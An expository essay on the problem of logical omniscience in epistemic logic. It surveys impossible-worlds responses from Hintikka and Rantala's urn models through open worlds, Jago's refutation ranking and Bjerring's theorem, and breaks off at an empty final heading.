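# Impossible worlds as an answer to the problem of logical omniscience

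## Why possible-worlds models make everyone logically omniscient (1962–1975)

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Its standard models use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, at which all the laws of classical logic hold. In these models, a person knows something when it is true in every possible world that her knowledge leaves open. It follows that everyone knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of whatever else she knows. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because no human being knows that much.

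In 1975, the Finnish logicians Jaakko Hintikka and Veikko Rantala published one remedy. It keeps the definition of knowledge but adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. An impossible world, in this sense, is a way things could not be, at which at least one law of classical logic fails. Some philosophers use the term more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) mentions a world in which someone other than Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. That would be impossible if his authorship were a necessary fact, although no law of logic fails there. Logical omniscience is a problem about logic, so the relevant worlds are those where logical laws fail.

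### The clause for knowledge

Hintikka set out the possible-worlds approach in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) using "model sets", which are partial descriptions of worlds. Later authors restated the idea in terms of whole worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains it with the example of Zoe, who wonders whether her yard contains only a hen, only a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe has sharp hearing but cannot see the yard. The hen clucks all the time, and the dog, if there is one, never barks.

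Zoe's hearing rules out the two worlds without a hen. It does not rule out the world with both animals, nor the actual world, with the hen alone. Those two are her accessible worlds, the ones that her knowledge has not ruled out. The clause for knowledge then runs:

> An agent knows A at a world w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w.

"There is a hen" is true at both accessible worlds, so Zoe knows it. "There is a dog" is true at only one of them, so she does not know whether there is a dog. If she goes to the window and sees no dog, she rules out one more world and knows more than before. On this picture, learning is ruling out worlds. Hintikka held this view for most of his career. Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, quote passages from 1969 and 2007 in which he describes knowledge as dividing all the possibilities into those compatible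 with what one knows and those incompatible with it.

The clause for belief has the same form but uses its own set of accessible worlds. For knowledge, logicians usually require the actual world to be among the accessible ones, which guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true. They don't require this for belief, because beliefs can be false.

### The proof of omniscience

Suppose an agent knows every sentence in a set of premises, and the premises together entail A. By the clause, all the premises are true at every world accessible to her. These are possible worlds, so the laws of classical logic hold at them, and A is true at them too. By the clause, then, she knows A.

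Logicians say that her knowledge is closed under logical consequence, where a set is closed under a rule if it contains everything the rule yields from its members. Logical truths are the special case of consequences that need no premises. They are true at every possible world, and therefore at every accessible one, so everyone in these models knows them.

The proof holds whichever possible worlds are accessible. Changing the accessible worlds changes which facts about hens and dogs Zoe knows, but it cannot make her fail to know a consequence of what she knows. The length and difficulty of the reasoning don't matter either. A tautology built from a hundred different simple sentences has a truth table with 2^100 rows, more than anyone could write out, but Zoe still knows the tautology in the model.

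The result is worse for belief in one respect, because many people hold beliefs that conflict in ways they have not noticed. No possible world is compatible with all of such a person's beliefs, so she has no accessible worlds. Every sentence is then trivially true at all accessible worlds, so in the model she believes every sentence.

### The forms of closure

"Logical omniscience" covers several principles, and they differ in how implausible they are. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven, of which five matter most:

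- **Logical truths.** The agent knows every logical truth.
- **Entailment.** If she knows A, and A entails B, she knows B.
- **Equivalence.** If she knows A, and A is logically equivalent to B, she knows B.
- **Known implication.** If she knows A, and also knows that if A then B, she knows B.
- **Conjunction.** If she knows A-and-B, she knows A and she knows B.

A case from mathematics shows that real people are not logically omniscient. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It follows from the axioms of standard set theory, but nobody had a proof until Andrew Wiles found one in the 1990s. Let C be the conjunction of the axioms that a proof needs, and F the theorem. A number theorist in 1990 knew C but not F, so her knowledge was not closed under entailment. She also did not know "If C then F",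 which is a logical truth. And because C entails F, C is logically equivalent to C-and-F. She knew C but not C-and-F, so her knowledge was not closed under logical equivalence either.

The case is not a counterexample to the last two principles on the list. She did not know F, but she also did not know that if C then F, so she had no known implication to apply. As for conjunction, it is hard to describe someone who knows that there is a hen and a dog but does not know that there is a hen.

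We cannot keep these two principles and drop the other three, because the two together imply closure under entailment. Suppose someone's knowledge obeys the principles for equivalence and conjunction, she knows A, and A entails B. Then A is equivalent to A-and-B, so she knows A-and-B, and so she knows B. Anyone who wants to keep the principle for conjunction without accepting closure under entailment has to give up the principle for equivalence.

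Closure under known implication also leads to full omniscience, because each step looks harmless but nothing limits the number of steps. Logicians can set up classical logic so that every proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is a premise, an elementary logical axiom, or the result of a single step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Suppose the number theorist knew the elementary axioms, each of which is easy to recognise, and her knowledge were closed under known implication. Then she would have known each line of the proof in turn, including the last, which is Fermat's Last Theorem.

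Jago calls closure under entailment the strongest of the seven forms and says that it implies the others. This is right if "entailment" covers what several premises entail together, as it does in the proof above, but not if it covers only what single premises entail. Suppose A and B are unrelated simple sentences, and an agent knows everything that follows from A alone, everything that follows from "if A then B" alone, and nothing else. Her knowledge is closed under entailment from single premises, yet she does not know B, because she never puts the two premises together. Possible-worlds models cannot represent this agent either, because if both premises are true at every accessible world, so is B.

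### Hintikka's first defence

Hintikka saw the difficulty in 1962. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he called it "clearly inadmissible" to infer that someone knows a proposition merely because it follows from another they know, since they may not see that it follows. He nevertheless kept his rules and changed his account of what they describe.

Suppose a man says that he knows the axioms of a theory but does not know whether some distant theorem is true. Hintikka proposed calling this "indefensible" rather than "inconsistent", which in ordinary life suggests irrationality or dishonesty. Someone could lead the man from what he says he knows to the theorem by steps he would accept, and after that it would be irrational of him to keep saying that he did not know whether the theorem was true. He would have reached the theorem himself if he had followed the consequences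 of his knowledge far enough. On this reading, the rule that takes us from "he knows the axioms" to "he knows the theorem" means that he could not defend denying the second against criticism, not that he actually has the theorem in mind.

Chisholm (1963), in *The logic of knowing*, objected to the word "indefensible". If a man has overlooked a consequence of what he knows, the statement that he does not know that consequence is true, and a true statement is not indefensible. Chisholm instead criticized "your neglect to draw all of the consequences of what you know" (quoted by Jago).

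A more serious objection lies behind this seemingly terminological dispute. Chisholm raised it first, and the philosopher Max Hocutt took it up in 1972. In Jago's reconstruction, the objection depends on what "indefensible" means. If we take Hintikka at his word, a denial of knowledge is indefensible when there is an argument that *this person would accept*. Indefensibility then fails to match Hintikka's logic in both directions. Practically everyone accepts, with little or no argument, that nothing is red all over and green all over at the same time. Denying knowledge of this is therefore indefensible, but it is not a truth of logic, and Hintikka's rules do not imply that everyone knows it. The rules do imply that people know sentences too long for any human being to read, which no argument would persuade them to accept, and conclusions they would reject on principle. Jago borrows an example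 from Timothy Williamson of a conspiracy theorist who holds that "all foxes are foxes" requires foxes to exist, and who believes that there are none. No argument will bring her to accept that all foxes are foxes, yet Hintikka's rules imply that she knows it.

The obvious repair is to drop the reference to the person and count a denial as indefensible whenever a logical proof exists. Indefensibility then matches the rules exactly. But the defence was meant to explain why someone who knows A should also know B whenever A entails B, and the repaired version shows only that B is provable from A, which nobody doubted. Hocutt concluded that epistemic logic, so understood, is just ordinary logic applied to things that people happen to claim to know.

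The objection seems right about ordinary knowledge. Hintikka's logic can still describe something else, such as ideal reasoners or the information implicit in what a person knows. Jago grants that this is enough for some purposes, especially in computer science, and Robert Stalnaker later gave a philosophical defence of closure. But reading the logic this way does not help with the number theorist of 1990, who had every axiom she needed and still did not know the theorem.

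### The four claims of 1975

By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind about where the trouble lay. He opened the paper *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975) by conceding that the assumption of logical omniscience is "obviously mistaken", and that a commitment to it seems to be a grave objection to the whole possible-worlds treatment of knowledge and belief. He then traced the problem to four claims, which in Jago's restatement come to this:

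1. An agent knows A at a world if and only if A is true at every world epistemically accessible from it.
2. Some agent knows some A that entails some B, and does not know B.
3. A sentence is a logical truth if and only if it is true at every logically possible world.
4. Every epistemically possible world is logically possible.

An "epistemically possible" world is one that is possible for all the agent knows. The four claims cannot all be true. By claim 2, some agent knows A but not B, even though A entails B. Because of this entailment, "if A then B" is a logical truth, so by claim 3 it is true at every logically possible world. By claim 4, those worlds include every world that is epistemically possible for her. Since she knows A, by claim 1 A is also true at all of her epistemically possible worlds. B is then true at all of them too, so by claim 1 she knows B, which contradicts claim 2.

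At least one of these claims must be rejected. Rejecting claim 1 would mean giving up the possible-worlds account of knowledge. Jago defends claim 2 against the view that deduction never gives anyone new information because the conclusion of a valid argument is already contained in its premises. He finds it hardly credible that mathematicians learned nothing from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claim 3 links logical truth to logical possibility and does not concern knowledge. Hintikka rejected claim 4, which he thought people usually assumed tacitly and perhaps without noticing. He argued that people follow the consequences of what they know only so far, so they may have to reckon with "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

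For the number theorist, this means adding one accessible world, where the axioms in C are true and Fermat's Last Theorem is false. That world is impossible, but in 1990 she could not rule it out. The old clause now gives the right result. C is true at all her accessible worlds and F is false at one of them, so she knows C but does not know F. When she reads and understands Wiles's proof, she rules out the impossible world, just as Zoe rules out the world with the dog when she looks through the window. The clause for knowledge and the account of learning are unchanged, but the account now covers learning by deduction as well as by observation. What she knows is still true, because the actual world is still accessible.

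Anyone who adds impossible worlds has to say what they are like. At a possible world, the laws of logic determine the truth of complex sentences once the simple ones are fixed. At the number theorist's impossible world, C is true and F is false, but that may not determine whether "if C then F" is true there. If the conditional behaves as usual, it is false, and her knowledge may still be closed under known implication. If the conditional can still be true at an impossible world like this, she could know C, know that if C then F, and still not know F. Rejecting claim 4 does not decide between these options.

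Allowing impossible worlds does not by itself settle which ones an agent can access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jago's view that a world where 0 equals 1 should not be epistemically possible for anyone, even though one where Fermat's Last Theorem is false may be. Hintikka wanted only worlds "so subtly inconsistent" that an everyday logician, however competent, could not perceive the inconsistency. He found them in Rantala's urn models, in which the available individuals can change from one quantifier to the next.

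## The first models: urn models and open worlds (1975–2011)

Urn models start from the idea that a quantified sentence describes a game between two players, usually called Eloise and Abelard. Eloise tries to show that the sentence is true, and Abelard tries to show that it is false. The quantifiers are "for every x", written ∀x, and "for some x", written ∃x. Abelard picks for "every" and Eloise picks for "some". In "everyone admires someone", for example, Abelard picks a person, and Eloise has to answer with somebody whom that person admires. At "A and B" Abelard chooses which half they go on with, at "A or B" Eloise chooses, and at "not" they swap roles. The sentence is true if Eloise has a strategy that wins whatever Abelard does.

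Hintikka compared each pick to drawing a ball from an urn. In ordinary logic the players put every individual back at once, so they always draw from the full stock. Rantala dropped this assumption in *Urn models* (1975), where the stock can change between draws and the change can depend on which individuals have been drawn so far. French's *A Sequent Calculus for Urn Logic* (2015) identifies two conditions that Rantala kept: the first draw is from the full stock, and the urn is never empty.

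### An urn with two individuals

Suppose there are only two individuals, a and b, and only a has the property F. The sentence ∀x∃y(Fx → Fy) means that for every x there is some y such that if x is F, then y is F. It is a truth of classical logic because Eloise can always answer with the same individual that Abelard drew. But if the first individual stays out of the urn during the second draw, Abelard can draw a and leave Eloise with only b. "If a is F, then b is F" is false, so a logical truth is false in this model, and the model represents an impossible world.

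French uses the same urn against an even simpler truth, ∀y(∀xFx → Fy), which says of anything you pick that if everything is F, then it is F. Abelard draws b, which is not F. With b out of the urn, "everything is F" comes out true, because only a is left to draw and a is F. The conditional is therefore false of b.

All sentences of quantifier depth 1 have their ordinary truth values, because their games involve only one draw, from the full urn. The depth of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. "Something is F and something is not F" has depth 1 because neither of its two quantifiers is inside the other. Abelard chooses one half, and the game ends after a single draw.

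An urn model is *d-invariant* if every sequence of up to d draws is available, including sequences that repeat an individual. A game over a sentence of depth d or less has at most d draws, so a d-invariant model agrees with the ordinary model about all such sentences. The urn above is 1-invariant but not 2-invariant, because a player cannot draw *a* twice in a row.

Jago defines d-invariance differently, by asking which *individuals* can turn up at each draw. In our urn, both a and b can turn up at the second draw, since b is available after a and a is available after b. His definition therefore wrongly counts the urn as 2-invariant, although a logical truth of depth 2 is false in it.

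Other urns behave normally for two draws and change at the third. Jago's example is "everyone knows someone who knows everyone", in a model where a knows both individuals and b knows only b. This is ordinarily false. If Abelard starts with b, Eloise has to answer with b, and Abelard wins by drawing a. If a is missing from the third draw, however, he has to draw b, and the sentence is true. (Jago's printed version removes b at the third draw instead of a, which leaves the sentence false.)

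### Depth as a measure of competence

Hintikka used the number d to measure an agent's logical competence. To spell out what a sentence of depth d means, the agent has to consider at most d successive draws, and Hintikka saw "no logically binding reason" for her to consider more. A d-invariant urn model looks like a possible world to an agent who considers only d draws, so he counted such models as accessible to her.

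An agent with competence 1 then has our two-individual urn among her accessible worlds, so she does not know ∀x∃y(Fx → Fy). An agent with competence 2 has ruled out that urn, but she cannot rule out urns that change at the third draw. Some impossible worlds remain accessible at every finite level of competence. This gives a precise sense to Hintikka's talk of worlds whose inconsistency is too subtle for a given reasoner to notice.

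Jago raises two objections. The first is that urns affect only quantifiers. "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual in every urn model, and Rantala proved that all propositional tautologies are true in all of them. Every agent therefore still knows even a tautology whose truth table has 2^100 rows. Each agent's knowledge is also closed under propositional consequence, and so under known implication.

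As we saw, anyone whose knowledge is closed under known implication and who knows the elementary axioms of logic knows every logical truth. So urn models can avoid omniscience only if agents don't know some of these axioms. French's sentence is one of them in standard systems, and an agent with competence 1 does not know it. Putting d − 1 idle quantifiers in front of it makes it hardly more difficult, but an agent with higher competence d does not know the resulting sentence. Yet she knows every tautology, even those that would take longer than the age of the universe to check, which seems the wrong way round.

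Jago also objects that depth does not measure competence. Suppose a mathematician has just proved a theorem of depth n. If understanding the theorem takes n draws, her competence must be at least n, and all her accessible worlds are n-invariant. But then she also knows any unrelated theorem of depth n − 1 that follows from axioms no deeper than n, even if she has never thought about it. Setting her competence below n would avoid this, but her competence would then have no clear connection with what she can understand or prove.

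The number theorist of 1990 raises the same dilemma. She understood both the axioms in C and Fermat's Last Theorem, F. If her competence is at least as great as the depth of both, F is true at all her accessible worlds, so according to the model she knew it. If her competence is lower, the model can allow that she did not know F, but only by dropping Hintikka's reason for using depth. I don't see how the urn theorist can keep that reason and also allow that she did not know F, so the claim that depth measures competence must be rejected.

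Later work on urn semantics addresses some of this. In *Game Semantics, Quantifiers and Logical Omniscience*, Mendonça (2022) uses a result from his earlier work that if every urn model is allowed, the only valid quantified sentences are those that propositional logic already validates. A reasoner could then understand "every" and "some" while knowing almost nothing about their logic, which Mendonça finds implausible. He therefore requires that every individual already drawn stay in the urn. Eloise can then repeat Abelard's choice, so ∀x∃y(Fx → Fy) and French's sentence are true again.

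Less obvious truths can still fail. One is ∃x∀y(Fx → Fy), which logicians often illustrate as "there is someone in the bar such that, if he drinks, everyone drinks". Mendonça lets even the first draw be from part of the stock. Suppose that only a is available at first, that b joins a for the second draw, and that only a drinks. Eloise has to draw a, Abelard answers with b, and the sentence is false. This separates obvious from unobvious truths better than depth does. But the new models treat "and", "or" and "not" exactly as the old ones did, so Jago's objection about tautologies still stands. Mendonça leaves open whether his approach extends to propositional logic.

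### Open worlds

In 1982 Rantala published a much more permissive semantics, which also deals with tautologies. It has possible worlds, where the usual rules determine the truth of complex sentences, and impossible worlds, where every sentence gets its truth value separately, however complex it is. "A and B" can therefore be true at an impossible world while A is false. Graham Priest, who argues for admitting such worlds without restriction, later called them open worlds.

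An agent still knows a sentence if it is true at every accessible world, but open worlds can now be accessible too. A sentence is valid if it is true at every possible world in every model. Open worlds are excluded from this definition because each sentence is false at some open world, so no sentence would be valid if they counted. The tautologies all remain valid, but an agent need not know them.

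In a small model, p and q are both true at a possible world w, so p → q is true there too. At an open world u, only p and p → q are true. Both worlds are accessible from w.

| Sentence | At w | At u | Does the agent know it at w? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | yes |
| p → q | true | true | yes |
| q | true | false | no |

Her knowledge is not closed under known implication, a result no urn model could produce. We can make the other closure principles fail in the same way. If "p and q" is the only sentence true at u, she knows the conjunction but neither conjunct. The earlier example of this, about a hen and a dog, seemed hard even to describe, but Rantala's semantics permits it as readily as it permits ignorance of Fermat's Last Theorem.

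### Is the model only a list?

Heinrich Wansing in 1990, and Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi in 1995, proved that such models can represent any state of knowledge. For any finite list of sentences and any possible world w, there is a model in which the agent at w knows exactly the sentences on the list.

The proof uses one open world, u, where the sentences on the list are true and all others are false. Let u be the only world accessible from w. By the clause for knowledge, the agent knows A if and only if A is true at u, and so if and only if A is on the list. The list may be inconsistent or contain sentences that are false at w, so the result suits belief better than knowledge. For knowledge, we can make w accessible too. The same argument then works for any list of sentences that are true at w and do not mention knowledge.

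Jago turns this into an objection. In any model with many accessible worlds, some open world makes true exactly the sentences that are true at all of them. We can replace the accessible worlds with that one world without changing what the agent knows, and then replace that world with the set of sentences true at it. Philosophers who prefer worlds to lists often complain that a list merely records what someone knows and explains nothing about it. If Jago is right, the same complaint applies to open worlds.

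Zoe had two accessible worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. We can replace them with a single open world where "there is a hen" and "there is a dog or there is no dog" are true, but neither "there is a dog" nor "there is no dog" is true. She knows exactly what she knew before. But when she looks out of the window and sees no dog, she now exchanges this open world for another where more sentences are true. This loses Hintikka's account of learning, on which she would rule out a world.

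A related worry is that open worlds make content too fine-grained. Many philosophers identify a sentence's content with the set of worlds where it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes content too coarse if there are only possible worlds, because impossible propositions are true at none of them and so all have the same content. With open worlds, no two sentences have the same content, because for any two different sentences there is an open world where one is true and the other is not. "There is a hen and a dog" and "there is a dog and a hen" then differ in content, although they seem to differ only in wording.

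Defenders of worlds can reply that properties of accessibility explain general principles about knowledge. If the actual world is always accessible, for example, whatever an agent knows is true. Jago answers that we can impose the same condition on a list by allowing only truths on it.

He thinks a better reply comes from what is possible *for all someone knows*. In a worlds model, A is possible for an agent in this sense if A is true at some accessible world. In 1990 it was possible, for all the number theorist knew, that Fermat's Last Theorem was false, and also that it was true. Representing this takes more than one accessible world. With only one, "true at some accessible world" and "true at every accessible world" amount to the same thing, so only what she knows would be possible for her. Jago's replacement therefore preserves what an agent knows but not what she leaves open. A second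 list could record the sentences she leaves open. To improve on the two lists, a theory of worlds needs some account of how they are related, and that requires some restriction on which worlds are accessible.

### Comparison with rival accounts

Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007) compares impossible worlds with three other approaches. The first simply lists the sentences an agent knows. The second, the awareness approach, uses only possible worlds but adds a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. She knows A if A is true at every accessible world and she is aware of A. In the third, the algorithmic approach, she knows A if a given procedure returns "yes" for A.

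All of these approaches can reproduce any finite list of known sentences. The awareness approach uses a model in which no world is accessible, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. Rantala's approach uses a model in which an open world is accessible but no possible world is.

The equivalence fails once at least one possible world has to be accessible. Everything an agent believes must then be true at a single possible world, so she cannot believe both p and not-p, whereas a plain list can contain both. The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches are also no longer equivalent to each other. In Halpern and Pucella's models, the same worlds are accessible from every possible world. Suppose an agent believes that she believes p. With impossible worlds, "she believes p" is true at some accessible possible world, so p is true at all accessible worlds, and she does believe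 p. With awareness, she may be aware of the sentence "I believe p" without being aware of p, in which case she believes that she believes p but does not believe p.

This difference matters only for belief. Halpern and Pucella prove that the two approaches validate exactly the same sentences if the actual world has to be accessible, as it does for knowledge.

Awareness models and impossible-worlds models of knowledge also differ once probability is added. Suppose the number theorist was certain of the axioms in C and 90 per cent confident of F. An awareness model assigns probability only to possible worlds, and F is true at every possible world where C is true, so F gets probability 1. Making her unaware of F doesn't change this, because awareness affects what she knows but not the probabilities. With impossible worlds, we can assign 0.9 to worlds where C and F are both true and 0.1 to an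 impossible world where C is true and F is false.

That is an advantage over awareness, but open worlds put very few constraints on her probabilities. She can also give F a probability of 0.9 and not-F a probability of 0.3, by putting 0.3 on a world where both are true, 0.6 on a world where only F is true, and 0.1 on a world where neither is. Halpern and Pucella's completeness proof uses the same construction to fit any probabilities between 0 and 1 to any finite set of sentences. A list with a number beside each sentence could represent the same probabilities, so their result does not answer Jago's charge.

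Halpern and Pucella's practical examples make a stronger case for impossible worlds. Suppose a certain large number is prime, but Alice does not know whether it is. An awareness model can have a single world, where the number is prime and Alice is unaware that it is. This captures her ignorance but not the fact that she regards both answers as open. If she is wondering about three such numbers, Halpern and Pucella would give her eight worlds, one for each combination of answers. Seven of them are impossible, but she cannot tell which. When she works out whether the first number is prime, she eliminates four worlds, so learning once again consists of ruling out worlds.

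At each of these eight worlds, "and", "or" and "not" behave normally, and only the facts about primes go wrong. Halpern and Pucella also propose a simple test to remove worlds that are clearly impossible. The test might exclude a world where 3 is not prime but keep one where 2^24036583 − 1 is not prime, though both numbers are prime. An agent who thinks for longer can apply a stronger test and exclude more worlds. Halpern and Pucella do not say in general how strong the test should be. They remark that philosophers had argued at length about what impossible worlds are but had given much less attention to how to choose them.

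## Which impossible worlds to admit: weaker logics, no logic, or only subtle impossibilities (1970s–2019)

The oldest way to choose impossible worlds is to make them obey a logic weaker than classical logic. Max Cresswell proposed this in the early 1970s, shortly before Hintikka and Rantala turned to urn models. One of his examples was intuitionistic logic, which does not allow inferring A from not-not-A. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), used a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every sentence.

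### A weaker logic

At Levesque's worlds, a simple sentence can be true, false, both or neither. Complex sentences follow familiar rules. "Not-A" is true when A is false, and false when A is true. "A and B" is true when both parts are, "A or B" is true when at least one part is, and "A → B" is short for "not-A or B".

Jago uses worlds of this kind in a small model with two accessible worlds. At one, p and q are simply true. At the other, p is both true and false, and q is neither. Because p is false at the second world, p → q is true there. The agent therefore knows p and knows p → q but does not know q, so her knowledge is not closed under known implication.

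But she does know "either q, or both p and not-p", because it is true at both worlds. In general, anyone in these models who knows A and A → B also knows "either B, or both A and not-A". Most people who knew this would dismiss the contradiction and conclude B. Jago sees no more reason to accept this closure principle than the one it replaces.

Agents are also omniscient in the weaker logic. For example, it still allows them to add double negations, so someone who knows p also knows p preceded by any even number of "not"s, even if there are more of them than electrons in the universe. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, give the example of a computer program that generates classical proofs until it runs out of resources. Describing this program as a perfect reasoner in some other logic would be wrong, because it reasons classically and its resources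 are limited.

The choice of logic also looks arbitrary. In the paraconsistent models, an agent can fail to infer B from A and A → B (modus ponens), but she cannot fail to infer A from "A and B". Jago objects in *Are Impossible Worlds Trivial?* that modus ponens is just as central to the meaning of "if" as the second inference is to the meaning of "and".

Cresswell held the unusual view that "and" and "not" have different meanings at his worlds, so a sentence that we would use to state a contradiction can be true there. He denied that contradictions in our sense of the words are true at these worlds. He conceded that this no more explains how a contradiction could be true "than calling birds 'pigs' shews us how pigs could fly".

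Jago replies that this makes the worlds useless for explaining ignorance of logic. First-year students can tell whether someone is using "and" according to its classical truth table. They could therefore rule out every world where people use it differently, and would know every tautology, which they don't. The same problem arises for the number theorist of 1990, who was wondering whether certain numbers exist, not whether mathematicians might have used the word "not" differently. A world that represents her ignorance has to make Fermat's Last Theorem false in the sense she understood it.

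### No logic at all

Daniel Nolan defended a far more generous policy in *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997). Under his comprehension principle, which specifies what worlds there are, every proposition that cannot be true is true in some impossible world.

Nolan's case for admitting a world for every impossibility comes from conditionals rather than knowledge. On the standard account, "if A had been true, B would have been true" is true when B is true at the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B is. Nolan thought this was wrong. It is true that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared. To tell the two conditionals apart, we need a world where Hobbes succeeds. Any impossibility can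 appear after "if", including the failure of any law of logic, so we need a world for each.

In this form, the principle guarantees a world where a given impossibility is true, but does not limit what else is true there. A single world where every sentence is true would satisfy it, but that world could not be used to model ignorance, which requires worlds where some sentences are *not* true. Bjerring and Skipper, who cite Nolan, therefore make the stronger assumption that every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences contains exactly the sentences true at some impossible world. This assumption yields Priest's open worlds.

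Jago argues that knowledge is not closed under the rules for any connective, so we need open worlds, which obey none of these rules. Suppose knowledge were closed under the standard rules for one connective, such as "and". Only the meaning of "and" and the nature of knowledge could explain this, he says. But the rules for "or", "if" and "not" are related to the meanings of those words in the same way, so knowledge would be closed under them too. Together, these rules yield every classical consequence, but knowledge is not closed under classical consequence.

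The first step is open to doubt. Perhaps knowing that there is a hen and a dog is just knowing that there is a hen and knowing that there is a dog. That would explain closure under the rules for "and" without implying anything about "if". Even so, anyone who wants to keep some rules and drop others needs to explain the difference.

With open worlds, an agent may know a conjunction without knowing either half, so nothing guarantees any logical competence. We can always make only a group of better-behaved worlds accessible, but, as Bjerring observes in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), knowing that a suitable group exists doesn't help without a method for finding it.

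### Only subtle impossibilities

David Lewis described what such a method should do in a letter to Priest, published in 2004. He thought he could reason about impossible situations, but only subtle ones, "rejecting suppositions that lead fairly to blatant impossibilities". Paraconsistent logic seemed to him off the topic because it deals with blatant contradictions. He agreed that impossible worlds would have many uses, but those uses seemed to require a distinction between subtle and blatant impossibilities, "and that's just what I don't understand". He suspected the distinction was a matter of degree and depended on context.

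Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, proposes to measure how subtle an impossibility is by how hard the world is to refute. A world consists of two lists of sentences, those it makes true and those it makes false. The lists can be any two, so a sentence may be on neither. To refute a world, we break its complex sentences into parts using fixed rules for each connective. This produces a tree that branches whenever a rule leaves two options. A branch closes when the same sentence appears on both lists. If every branch closes, the world is impossible, and its rank is the number of points in the smallest such tree, including the starting point.

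| True at the world | False at the world | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | 1 |
| p and q | p | 2 |
| p, p → q | q | 3 |
| p, q, p → (q → r) | r | 5 |

In the third row, for instance, p → q can be true only if p is false or q is true. Both options contradict what is already on the lists, so the tree has a starting point and two closed branches. Worlds that nobody could refute have infinite rank.

An agent can access only worlds whose rank is high enough. Jago says that rank relates to being possible for all someone knows as height relates to being tall, with clear cases at both ends but no clear boundary between them. Blatantly impossible worlds still exist on his view, because he uses them to give contradictory sentences a content, but they are never accessible to a rational agent.

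### Bjerring's theorem

Bjerring proved that this policy cannot work if worlds are maximal, that is, if each world makes every sentence or its negation true. He treats a world as the set of sentences true at it. He calls a world blatantly impossible if it contains a sentence and its negation, or if a single inference from its sentences produces such a pair. An impossible world is subtly impossible if producing such a pair takes more than one inference.

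The theorem concerns propositional logic, with "not" and "if" as the basic connectives:

> Every maximal impossible world is blatantly impossible.

The proof needs only modus ponens and a rule that leads from not-(A → B) to A and to not-B. The second rule counts as one step because a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

Take any maximal world that is *not* blatantly impossible. We can show that it is possible, in three steps.

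1. **Negation behaves normally.** The world contains A or not-A, because it is maximal. It does not contain both, because that would be blatant. So not-A is true there exactly when A is not.
2. **Conditionals behave normally.** Suppose A → B and A are true but B is not. Then not-B is true, and modus ponens yields B, a contradiction in one step. Now suppose A → B is not true. Then not-(A → B) is true, and yields A and not-B in one step. To avoid a contradiction, A must be true and B must not be. So A → B is true exactly when A is not true or B is.
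3. **The world is therefore possible.** These are the rules of the classical truth tables. If we start with the simple sentences true at the world, the truth tables make true exactly the complex sentences that are true there. All its sentences can be true together, so it is logically consistent.

A maximal world that escapes blatant impossibility is thus not impossible at all, which proves the theorem.

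Maximality can reduce the number of steps needed to refute an inconsistent set. The set {p, q, p → (q → r), not-r} is only subtly inconsistent, because refuting it takes two applications of modus ponens, one to reach q → r and another to reach r. But a maximal world that contains these four sentences must also contain q → r or its negation. If it contains q → r, then with q it yields r in one step, contradicting not-r. If it contains not-(q → r), then p and p → (q → r) yield q → r in one step, contradicting that negation. Similarly, adding q → r to either list in the last row of the table lowers its rank in Jago's ranking from 5 to 3.

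Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics, and the number theorist's impossible world, where C is true and Fermat's Last Theorem is false, shows why. Suppose this world is maximal, and take a proof of the theorem from C in the format described earlier, where every line is a premise, an elementary axiom or the result of modus ponens. The last line is false at this world, so there must be a first false line. It isn't a premise, because C is true there. It is therefore either an elementary axiom, which is easy to recognise as true, or a line that follows in one step from earlier lines that are all true at the world. However long the proof is, a maximal world has to go wrong at a particular line, so the impossibility is less subtle than the proof's length suggests.

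A contradiction can be one step long and still be hard to find, because nobody surveys all the sentences true at a world, and the offending line may be deep inside a very long proof. "Blatant" may therefore be the wrong word, but the problem about competence remains. If such a world is accessible to the number theorist and she knows the earlier lines, she fails to know something that follows from them by a single modus ponens.

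### Partial worlds and the chain argument

Partial worlds, which leave some sentences undecided, offer a way around Bjerring's theorem. A partial world can contain just p, q, p → (q → r) and not-r. Because it leaves q → r undecided, no single inference refutes it. A partial world can also make C true and Fermat's Last Theorem false while leaving the middle of the proof undecided.

But if that first world is accessible, the agent does not know q → r, even if she knows p and p → (q → r), from which it easily follows. Bjerring raises a related worry about worlds where hardly anything is true. Competent agents should know that if A then A, so worlds where this is not true are too small to be accessible, and someone has to decide how much must be true at a world for it to be accessible.

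Agents would know every consequence of what they know if we adopted the natural remedy, which is to require that every accessible world contain whatever follows from its truths in one step. Every proof is a finite chain of single steps, so a world closed under one-step inference is closed under all such chains. Closure under known implication led to omniscience for the same reason. Our partial world would have to add q → r, and then r, which contradicts not-r. Requiring closure under two steps or ten would have the same result.

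Bjerring and Skipper point out that this argument does not depend on worlds. Anyone who believes every trivial consequence of her beliefs must also believe the distant ones.

Even Bjerring's description of a competent agent must be read carefully for this reason. In his 2013 paper, the agent knows everything she can infer in one step from what she already knows. He adds that if she knows "(A and B) and C", she may not know A, since inferring A takes two steps. But she does know "A and B", which is one step away, and A is one step from that, so by the same requirement she knows A too. The description is coherent only if the requirement applies once, to an initial stock of knowledge, and not again to what she infers from it.

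### Are the gaps indeterminate?

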